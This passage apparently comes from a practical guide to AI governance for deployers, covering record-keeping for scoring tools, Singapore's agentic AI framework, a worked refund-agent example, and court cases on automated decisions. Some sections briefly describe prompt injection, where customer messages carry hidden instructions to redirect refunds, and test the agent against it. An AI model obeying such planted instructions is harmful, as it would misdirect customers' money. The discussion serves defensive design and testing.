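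Many databases store a score without recording which version of the tool produced it. The vendor's release dates can show which version it was only if the vendor moved every customer to the new version at once. Running the old file through the tool again may not help, because the vendor may have retired that version, and some tools built on language models give the same file different scores on different runs.

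This could cause trouble in Colorado. The August draft would have required the employer to show the version number as soon as an applicant followed the link in her notice, without asking her to prove her identity. A page that showed only the current version would have misinformed everyone scored by an earlier one. The simplest page that works lists each version with the dates and jobs for which the employer used it.

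Alerts fail when there are too many of them. If the employer tracks 20 figures a month and sends an alert whenever one moves by more than two standard errors, it will get about 11 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A threshold of three standard errors would produce fewer than one a year, and the rise in May would still have triggered an alert.

Employers need to calculate the impact ratio over a longer period. If the true ratio is 0.89, a single month's figure will fall below 0.80 by chance more than one time in five. With six months of data, that falls to about 3 per cent, though a real problem then takes longer to appear. Whatever the thresholds, a named person needs to read each alert and record what they did about it, including the reason if they took no action. An unread alert is worse evidence than no alert, because it shows that the employer had the information.

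Some employers write the missing records only after a complaint arrives. Twelve monthly reports with the same creation date will not persuade an investigator, and presenting them as originals is worse than having a gap in the records. An employer can honestly reconstruct some of what happened from the application, the log and the emails, provided it labels the result as a reconstruction and dates it correctly. An inexpensive precaution is to save each month's entry to storage that dates files automatically and prevents staff from altering them.

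## Limits and approval points for AI agents

The applicant-scoring tool produces a score, which has no effect until a recruiter acts on it. An AI agent acts by itself through other software. Suppose the employer also sells clothes online, and its Dublin office uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the delivery record, works out the amount, pays it and writes to the customer. At six actions per request, 2,000 requests a week require about 12,000 actions.

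Checking each action for 30 seconds would take 100 hours a week, so the employer would have to pay two or three people to watch software it bought to save staff time. The checks would probably also be poor, because almost every action would be correct, which encourages automation bias. Checking afterwards doesn't help much either, since the money has already gone. The employer has to pick the few actions that need a person, put hard limits on the others, and check a sample.

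The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains how to set limits and approval points for AI agents. An update on 20 May added new practices and case studies, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* places it among Singapore's non-binding guidelines.

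### Limits on tools, data and autonomy

The first of the framework's four parts covers planning. IMDA advises organisations to ask how much error the task tolerates, what data the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo what it does. Some tasks suit an ordinary program better. If an agent is suitable, it should have only the tools and data it needs, a set procedure to follow, and its own identity, linked to an accountable person or department. Its authority should not exceed that of the person it acts for.

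IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. An agent told never to pay strangers might still do so if a customer tricks it with a cleverly worded message. If the payment system allows refunds only to the original card, such a message can't redirect the money.

Before launching an agent to replace its IT helpdesk software, the Singapore company Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

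| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to account codes | The agent diagnoses the fault, and an engineer approves the fix |
| 10% | Security changes, software releases | People only |

Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. That is doubtful, because a person given access by mistake still knows the salaries she has read after the access is withdrawn. The auditors also rely on the agent's record of its own reasoning, although IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. An auditor should check whether the person who received access was entitled to it. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence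 fees but gives no figure for the errors its audits found.

### Approval points

In the second part, on accountability, IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database outside its task. Users may add their own approval points.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending messages, which, read literally, would mean a person has to approve every refund again. But the framework also describes an arrangement in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The Dublin office uses this arrangement, with a person approving any refund above €200. If 4 per cent of requests exceed that amount, the approver sees 80 a week, which take eight hours at six minutes each.

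An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains in plain language what a complicated command would do before an engineer approves it. For high-risk actions, the request can also require the approver to write a reason. IMDA advises blocking the action by default if the approver is unreachable, so an agent should not pay a refund until someone approves it.

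IMDA also suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change proposals and how quickly they respond, and looking for approvers whose patterns differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but it is weak evidence by itself, as is the rate at which a recruiter departs from the score.

### Controls, tests and a gradual start

The third part covers technical controls, testing and monitoring. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin.

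Salaries and account numbers stay inside a secure hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference codes and flags. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that the credential does not allow, and records each step in a log that nobody can alter. These are strong controls against an agent that somebody has tricked. A ceiling on the total would not catch a mistake that stays under it, such as paying one employee's expenses to another, so the company still needs to test the calculations.

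IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow, including which tools it calls and in what order, and repeating the tests because the same input can produce different behaviour. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, an agent filling in social assistance applications often included personal details that the forms did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. A test that only checked whether the agent completed the form would have missed this. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) promises separate guidelines on testing agents.

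GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in stages from October 2025. At first only its own staff could use them, only on lower-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile it built central logging and a controlled route to approved tools, and had testers attack the safeguards. In the second phase it is extending access to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. Constant approval requests tired its developers, so GovTech let the agents run some commands inside a closed environment without approval.

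### Informing the people who use an agent

The framework's fourth part distinguishes between people who deal with an agent and staff who work with one. Customers should learn at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data and whom they can contact. The Dublin office could tell them that the agent pays small refunds itself and that a person decides larger ones. The office needn't publish the €200 figure, because that would show dishonest customers how much to claim.

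Staff also need training in how the agent fails and enough practice to do the work without it. If the refund team never handles a request by hand, it won't be able to take over when someone stops the agent.

### How far EU and US law reaches agents

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. The Act's transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people since 2 August 2026. Additional duties will apply to agents in high-risk uses from December 2027. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

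Refunds are not on the Act's high-risk list, so the Act's oversight duties would not apply to the Dublin agent. If the office let the agent decide which customers could pay by instalments, the agent might be evaluating creditworthiness, which is on the list.

An employer can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing a task among several agents. Suppose one agent reads CVs, another ranks the applicants and a third sends the rejections. Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software, reads the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as treating such a chain as one system. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) and a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons give the same interpretation.

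The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also classify a general office agent as high-risk if its provider markets it for any kind of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening job applicants. The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final.

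Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 81 pages of guidance on agentic AI on 18 February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. JD Supra's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* describes the guidance's "Rule of 2", under which a system should never combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. The refund agent reads whatever customers write and issues refunds on its own, so it should not also have access to card numbers. The payment system can hold the card numbers and give the agent an order reference instead, much as Terminal 3 does with salaries.

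According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, an agent does not always need its own data protection impact assessment, though adding an agent can be a reason to revise an existing assessment. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2026), and an advisory council on digital technology suggested stronger transparency rules or mandatory human validation for the most critical decisions. Their note, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties and Council for AI* dates to 20 July, proposes future rules and does not yet require anyone to add an approval point.

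In the US, Colorado's and California's tests depend on the part an output plays in a decision about a person, so they can cover an agent as easily as a scoring tool. An agent that rejects job applicants by itself would fall under both. Refunding a coat is not a consequential decision in Colorado, so the ADMT Act would not require the employer to keep records on an agent that does only that.

### The refund agent's file

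The employer should keep one anyway, starting with a list of permissions:

| Action | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages and orders | Only the order in the request | Order database |
| Refund up to €200 per order | Pay the original card without approval | Payment system |
| Refund more than €200 per order | Propose an amount to a named approver | Payment system |
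| All refunds together | Up to €15,000 a day | Payment system |
| See card numbers or change orders | Nothing | The agent has no access |

The €200 limit has to apply to the whole order, because otherwise the agent could refund €300 in two payments of €150. If the average refund below the limit is €40, the agent normally pays out about €11,000 a day. The ceiling on total refunds leaves room for a busy day and caps the loss if a fault appears overnight.

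The second document is the test report. The employer wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent gets fewer than 1 per cent of refunds wrong. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 correct refunds in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. An agent that passes 299 cases without an error therefore meets the standard. If the employer allows one error, it needs 473 cases, because the chance of at most one error at that rate, 0.99⁴⁷³ + 473 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁷², is also just under 5 per cent.

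The longer test is less likely to fail a good agent. An agent that is wrong once in 500 refunds would fail the 299-case test about 45 per cent of the time and the 473-case test about 24 per cent of the time. The employer must choose between the tests in advance. If it could start with 299 cases and extend the test to 473 after finding an error, an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing.

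Each case has to be a complete refund. If each of the six steps were right 99 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, only 94 per cent of refunds would be right. The report might read:

> From 15 to 19 February 2027 we tested version 2.1 in a copy of the payment system that moves no money. Niamh Daly drew 473 of last year's requests at random, and two colleagues agreed the correct refund for each before the agent saw it. On 8 February we set the pass mark at one error. The agent made one error, refunding a €6.50 delivery charge that was not due. We also sent 40 messages with hidden instructions to pay another account, and the agent made none of those payments.

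The hidden instructions need their own test because an attacker chooses the message, so the error rate on ordinary requests doesn't predict the result. The random sample includes only about 19 refunds above €200. Even with no errors among them, the true error rate for large refunds could be as high as 15 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the approver. A pass still allows up to 19 wrong refunds a week among the 1,920 below the limit, or about €770 at the average amount. The manager who approves the launch should record that she accepts this.

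The agent then starts in stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 March | Proposes refunds for 100 requests a week; staff make every payment | Staff have explained every difference between their refund and the agent's |
| 15 March–11 April | Pays up to €50 alone, for 500 requests a week | No more than one error in the weekly samples |
| From 12 April | Pays up to €200 alone, for all requests | None; the samples continue |

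From stage two, somebody checks 60 random refunds a week, which takes three hours at three minutes each. After five weeks, the employer has another 300 cases and can repeat the calculation with real refunds. Approvals and samples together take 11 hours a week, compared with 100 hours for checking every action.

The stop procedure can be short:

> Anyone in customer service can press "Pause refunds", which cancels the agent's access to the payment system. New requests go to the staff queue. Access also ends automatically when refunds reach €15,000 in a day. Only Niamh Daly restarts the agent, and she records why. In the drill on 3 March, the last payment went out 40 seconds after the decision to stop.

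The switch cuts off the agent's access to the money, so it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. EU consumer law normally gives a seller 14 days to repay a customer who withdraws from an online purchase, so refunds cannot stay in the queue for long.

Last comes the action log, here with extracts from Friday 16 April 2027:

| Time | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:02 | Agent, version 2.1 | Read request 20418 about a torn coat |
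| 10:14:06 | Agent, version 2.1 | Found the order: €260 paid |
| 10:14:09 | Agent, version 2.1 | Proposed €260, which the payment system held |
| 10:31:40 | Aoife Byrne | Opened the proposal |
| 10:35:12 | Aoife Byrne | Changed it to €200, because the customer had €60 back on 6 April |
| 10:35:13 | Payment system | Paid €200 to the original card |
| 16:52:10 | Aoife Byrne | Opened the proposal for request 20533: €340 |
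| 16:52:13 | Aoife Byrne | Approved it, with no reason |

### Failures that such a file reveals

Ms Byrne spent three and a half minutes on the morning request and found an earlier refund that the agent had missed. She spent three seconds on the afternoon request, which is not long enough to read a customer's complaint. One quick approval may be a slip, but if 30 of the week's 80 approvals took less than five seconds, most of them late on Friday, she is probably clearing a queue before going home. The employer could add a second approver, require a reason for each approval, and plant a few wrong proposals to see whether she catches them.

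The morning entry also shows a fault in the permissions. The payment system should refuse any refund that brings the total refunded above what the customer paid. Without that rule, the agent could make the same mistake on a €90 order and pay the refund without anyone's approval.

Other failures appear only when someone compares the documents:

- The log contains an action that the permission list doesn't allow, such as a changed delivery address. Somebody gave the agent a new tool and told nobody.
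- The log shows version 2.3, but the test report covers 2.1. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model.
- Refunds cluster between €190 and €200, which suggests that customers, or the agent, have found the limit.
- Stage three began before anyone had read the samples from stage two.
- The daily ceiling stopped the agent three times in May, and each time somebody simply raised it.
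- One approver's login was in use while she was on holiday.

### Voluntary guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A customer who loses money through an agent's mistake may have to prove that the company was negligent. The court then asks what precautions a reasonable company would have taken, and it may look at published guidance to see which precautions people knew about and found practical. IMDA's framework could serve as such guidance, and the case studies add evidence that companies used approval tiers, spending ceilings and staged rollouts in 2026. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal applied a reasonable-care test to an airline's chatbot without needing any law on AI.

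The framework's weight would vary. A court in Dublin or Denver does not have to follow Singaporean guidance, and a bank in Singapore should look first to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines. The framework also sets no error rate, sample size or minimum review time, so almost any company could claim to follow it. The employer's file, with its 473 cases, pass mark and drill, is better evidence.

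The same guidance can help the customer. IMDA lists short response times as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue, and the employer's log records a €340 approval that took three seconds. If nobody looked into it, the customer's lawyer can point out that the employer's file contained both the warning and the evidence.

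## What courts have asked deployers to show

Few courts have ruled on whether people supervised an automated system well enough. The clearest ruling went against Uber, which could not prove its claim to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that staff investigated drivers before blocking their accounts. Judges in other cases mostly dealt with related questions, such as whether an organisation could explain a result, who was liable for a tool, and which documents the parties had to disclose. Some cases have reached only a preliminary order, which establishes much less than a judgment.

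| Case | Stage reached | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Ola drivers, Amsterdam, 2023 | Judgment on appeal | A company that claims human review needs evidence of it |
| *SCHUFA*, EU Court of Justice, 2023 | Binding interpretation of EU law; a German court decides the dispute | A score can itself be an automated decision |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU Court of Justice, 2025 | Binding interpretation; a Vienna court decides the dispute | People can demand an explanation they can understand |
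| SyRI, The Hague, 2020 | Judgment; the state did not appeal | A state that keeps its risk model secret may be unable to justify using it |
| Houston teachers, Texas, 2017 | Claim allowed to go to trial, then settled | Secret scores may deny public employees a fair procedure |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, California, since 2023 | Rulings before trial | Applicants may be able to sue the vendor of a screening tool |
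| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia, 2024 | Final decision of a small-claims tribunal, not binding on other courts | A company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers |
| *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, Minnesota, since 2023 | Order on disclosure | Records of oversight are relevant evidence |

None of the three US cases has decided whether anyone's oversight was adequate.

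### Whether a person was really involved

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam court gave three linked judgments on drivers' claims against Uber and Ola Cabs. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of that case, *April 2023*, the drivers lost significant income, and nobody from Uber contacted them personally or heard their side.

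Uber replied that people had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* (2023), its evidence was that software detected possible fraud and two members of a risk team then followed internal protocols. The lower court had accepted that people were involved. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). The AI Incident Database, whose account favours the drivers, adds that Uber failed to make its reviewers' qualifications clear.

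| What Uber told the court | What it did not show | What the employer in the example could produce |
|---|---|---|
| A team in Krakow investigated every fraud signal by hand | Any example, or any number, of drivers whom the team spoke to before a final decision | Ms Pruitt's review record and the applicant's email of 4 March |
| Members of the risk team decided | Their qualifications | Her mandate and training record |
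| Internal protocols governed the work | What staff did in these drivers' cases | The recruiter's notes on the individual file |

The court did not find that the staff in Krakow had done nothing. Uber knew how its own process worked but described it only in general terms. An employer that produced its review policy but nothing from the rejected applicant's file would have the same problem.

The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a ruling six months later that Uber had not complied. Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply.

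In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations. According to CNIL, which cooperated in the case, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud, or suspended or closed them for low customer ratings. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber has said it will appeal, so a court may still disagree with the regulator's reading of the law.

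Uber also faces a collective action in the Netherlands over pay and the allocation of rides. The claimant foundation, WIE International, alleges in its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that software makes both decisions without human intervention. Its economists estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in the Dutch dataset now earn less per hour. No court has tested these claims. The economists used data that drivers had obtained through access requests, so an employer's answer to one applicant's request may also become evidence in a larger case.

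In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) considered a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her her score and described its method in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

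The court held that the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the lender drew strongly on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the bank would not have had the information. The law firm Michalsons notes that the German court still had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

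The employer can check from its own records whether recruiters follow the score in "almost all cases". Suppose the Dublin office's log shows that 3,200 applicants scored below the cut-off in a year and recruiters rejected 3,190 of them, or 99.7 per cent. An applicant could argue that the score had decided her case, even though a recruiter made the rejection. The employer could distinguish *SCHUFA*, because its recruiters see the whole application and a bank often sees little beyond the score. It would then need evidence that they had read the applications, and notes on the 3,190 rejections would be much better evidence than the ten exceptions.

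### Whether the deployer can explain the result

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as unable to pay. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not properly explained the result. The agency supplied nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declared itself satisfied.

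CK went back to court in Vienna, where the judges appointed an expert to list the information the agency owed her. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produce the same value. To let her check the answer, the agency would also have had to disclose a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a year.

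The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The CJEU said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

For the payroll applicant from Denver, such an explanation might read, "Your score was 41 and our cut-off is 60. With five years of payroll experience instead of three, your score would have been 63." She has seven years of experience, so she could see that the tool had miscounted. To write this explanation, the employer has to rescore her application with one fact changed, using the same version of the tool. If the vendor may have retired that version by the time she asks, the contract should require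 the vendor to calculate and store the comparison when it first scores each applicant.

The agency's other defence was trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied access if answering would reveal a business secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Dublin office can do this only if its licence lets it pass on the vendor's confidential material, so it should check that clause before anyone requests access.

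The Amsterdam court had already rejected a similar defence from Uber and Ola. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš's (2023) commentary on the three judgments, the court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. The companies had to disclose the factors they took into account and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision.

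The Amsterdam court confined this right to decisions without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš criticises that reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020. The narrow reading gives employers an odd incentive, because proving genuine review also removes the applicant's right to this kind of explanation. The EU AI Act's right to an explanation will fill much of that gap once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

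The District Court of The Hague dealt with secrecy on a larger scale in February 2020. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link public bodies' records and identify people at higher risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The state argued that a risk report led only to an investigation by officials, and that disclosing the risk model would let people change their behaviour to avoid detection.

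The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had not published SyRI's model or indicators, and the law did not require it to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The judges could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. They held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under the GDPR. The officials who handled the reports could not remedy the defect, because the state had not shown how the software chose the people they investigated.

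Houston's school district used scores bought from the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and had set a goal of removing 85 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS treated its source code as a trade secret. The district did not verify the scores, and said it could not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score because the change would alter other teachers' scores.

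In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that might cost them their jobs. He dismissed their other constitutional claims. In his view, the remedy for a secret algorithm would be to end the employment policy without making the vendor disclose the algorithm. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The constitutional right to fair procedure binds public bodies, so a private employer in Denver would not face the same claim. A public hospital in the United States that licensed the applicant-scoring tool might face it, at least from existing staff.

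### Who answers for the tool

Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He sued Workday in 2023, after being rejected every time. Four other plaintiffs over 40 allege that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025.

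Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of those employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated rejecting candidates to its tools. Mobley cited a rejection that arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. If an employer's recruiters do read applications but its database sends emails overnight, the employer should log the time of the decision separately from the time of the email.

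The May 2025 order allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The central issue is whether the recommendations disadvantage them as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the judge thought common evidence could address this issue, however much weight individual employers gave the recommendations. So at this stage, having careful recruiters does not keep a customer's applicants out of the case. Workday can challenge the grouping after the parties exchange evidence in discovery.

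In March 2026, Judge Lin allowed applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, which concern a practice's effect and need no proof of intent, under the federal age discrimination statute. Workday argued, HR Dive reports, that the statute protects only existing employees from such effects, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held. In June, Judge Lin granted part of Workday's motion but kept the claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

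The employment lawyer Bussing (2026) sums up the March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She is right about its legal weight, since a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate, and a higher court could still reject the age theory. But if the June ruling stands, a Denver applicant might be able to sue a Californian vendor under California law over a Colorado job.

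The litigation already affects employers that are not defendants. HR Dive also describes a 2025 dispute over how applicants could find out whether they had used Workday. The judge accepted that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company, and told it to give a list of employers to an administrator. Parties in federal cases can also subpoena documents from outsiders, so an employer may have to produce its records on a vendor's tool even if no applicant sues it.

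In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot, suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

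In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. He received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could show its test results and a prompt correction after an earlier complaint would have a better argument on reasonable care, though it might still lose.

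### What UnitedHealth must hand over

In *Estate of Lokken*, families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care, to refuse payment for nursing-home stays. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Federal law displaced several of the families' claims, but the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had said in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on coverage.

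An employer can create a similar problem by promising on its careers page that a recruiter reads every application. If its log shows ten rejections in a minute, proving the promise false is easier than proving a breach of any AI law. Applicants have no insurance contract to enforce, but a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive.

UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of discovery to cover only whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it decided what the company had to produce. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers seven kinds of request:

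| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handling | Policies and training for nursing-home claims since 2017, and documents that discuss or analyse the program | Records on types of facility where it does not use the program |
| Design | How the program works, its aims and expected benefits, whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the underlying medical guidelines |
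| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay, and related records of buying the program's owner, naviHealth | The companies' total value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into its use of AI on these claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Staff | Appraisal, pay and disciplinary records of those who recommend how much care to cover, since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
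| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on the program, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Decision-makers | Names and contact details of those involved in the decisions on 300 patients, and the names of everyone who trained staff to use the program | The names of thousands of others |

UnitedHealth objected that the records of its AI Review Board were irrelevant to a contract claim. The judge held that documents on the company's oversight of the program were directly relevant to the conduct the families alleged. She also included records from the two years before UnitedHealth began using the program, because a change in denials, incentives or training when it began could be circumstantial evidence. A US Senate report had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such claims more than doubled after it adopted the program.

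In the employer's case, the equivalent documents would include the proposal to buy the tool. Suppose it promised to save 1,000 recruiter hours a year. With 12,000 applications, that means cutting five minutes from each, enough to reduce a six-minute read to a one-minute glance. The mandate might give Ms Pruitt all the time she needs, but the proposal would show what the company expected to happen. Bonus plans matter for the same reason. The employer should compare these papers with its oversight policy before launch and correct whichever is wrong.

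The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) suggests that the order's reasoning could apply to other kinds of insurance, but another judge could weigh the burden differently. The order does not settle whether doctors really made the decisions. UnitedHealth later asked for more time to produce the documents, and the court agreed in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August the parties were still arguing over whether the company could add a late defence, as *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) shows.

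### Evidence under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. It mainly holds manufacturers liable, but also others in the supply chain, such as importers. Member states must write it into national law.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose it, Article 10 lets the court presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes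 proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

The Directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they did not use professionally. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability by themselves, so a rejected job applicant could not normally claim under the Directive.

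A hospital that uses software to recommend insulin doses is closer to the cases the Directive was written for. If a wrong dose harms a patient, she can sue the software's manufacturer, which stays fully liable to her even if a nurse's mistake contributed. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law. Both would want the log showing what the software recommended, what the nurse saw and whether the nurse changed the dose.

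A deployer can also become a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. The hospital would risk this if it retrained the dosing software on its own patients' data without the vendor's agreement.

A company that remains only a deployer faces no matching EU rule on evidence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order both users and providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence about them, but withdrew it in 2025. In Dublin, ordinary Irish discovery rules determine what a court can order an employer to disclose, and applicants can also obtain data about themselves through GDPR access requests.

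### When good records harm the deployer

In the employer's test with planted errors, recruiters caught only 17 of 50 undervalued foreign diplomas. Suppose the employer repeats the test, gets the same result on 31 July 2027 and files the report. In December it rejects an engineer with an Indian degree and a low score. Her lawyer obtains the report, which shows that for four months the employer knew its recruiters missed about two out of three such errors, and that it scored another 4,000 people without changing anything.

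The harm comes from those four months. California's civil rights rules make both anti-bias testing and the employer's response to the results relevant to a claim. In a federal age discrimination case, neglecting a known problem could support an argument that the violation was wilful, and a finding of wilfulness doubles an award of lost pay.

Under the California rules, the absence of testing also counts, even though a lawyer might advise an employer not to test so that the file contains less to quote. Colorado and California require employers to keep applications and scores for years, so a claimant's expert can calculate the selection rates that the employer did not. Uber's case shows how little a company can prove without specific evidence.

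The employer is better protected if it promptly records what it did next. If it sent all files with foreign diplomas to a specialist from 9 August, the engineer's lawyer would have a much weaker case, and the engineer's application would have been read properly. US evidence rules encourage such fixes, because a claimant generally cannot use a fix made after the harm to prove that the employer was at fault before it. Many courts do, however, admit the investigation that led to the fix. If the employer decides not to act, a recorded reason such as "only three applicants in a year" may also persuade a court.

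### What legal privilege protects

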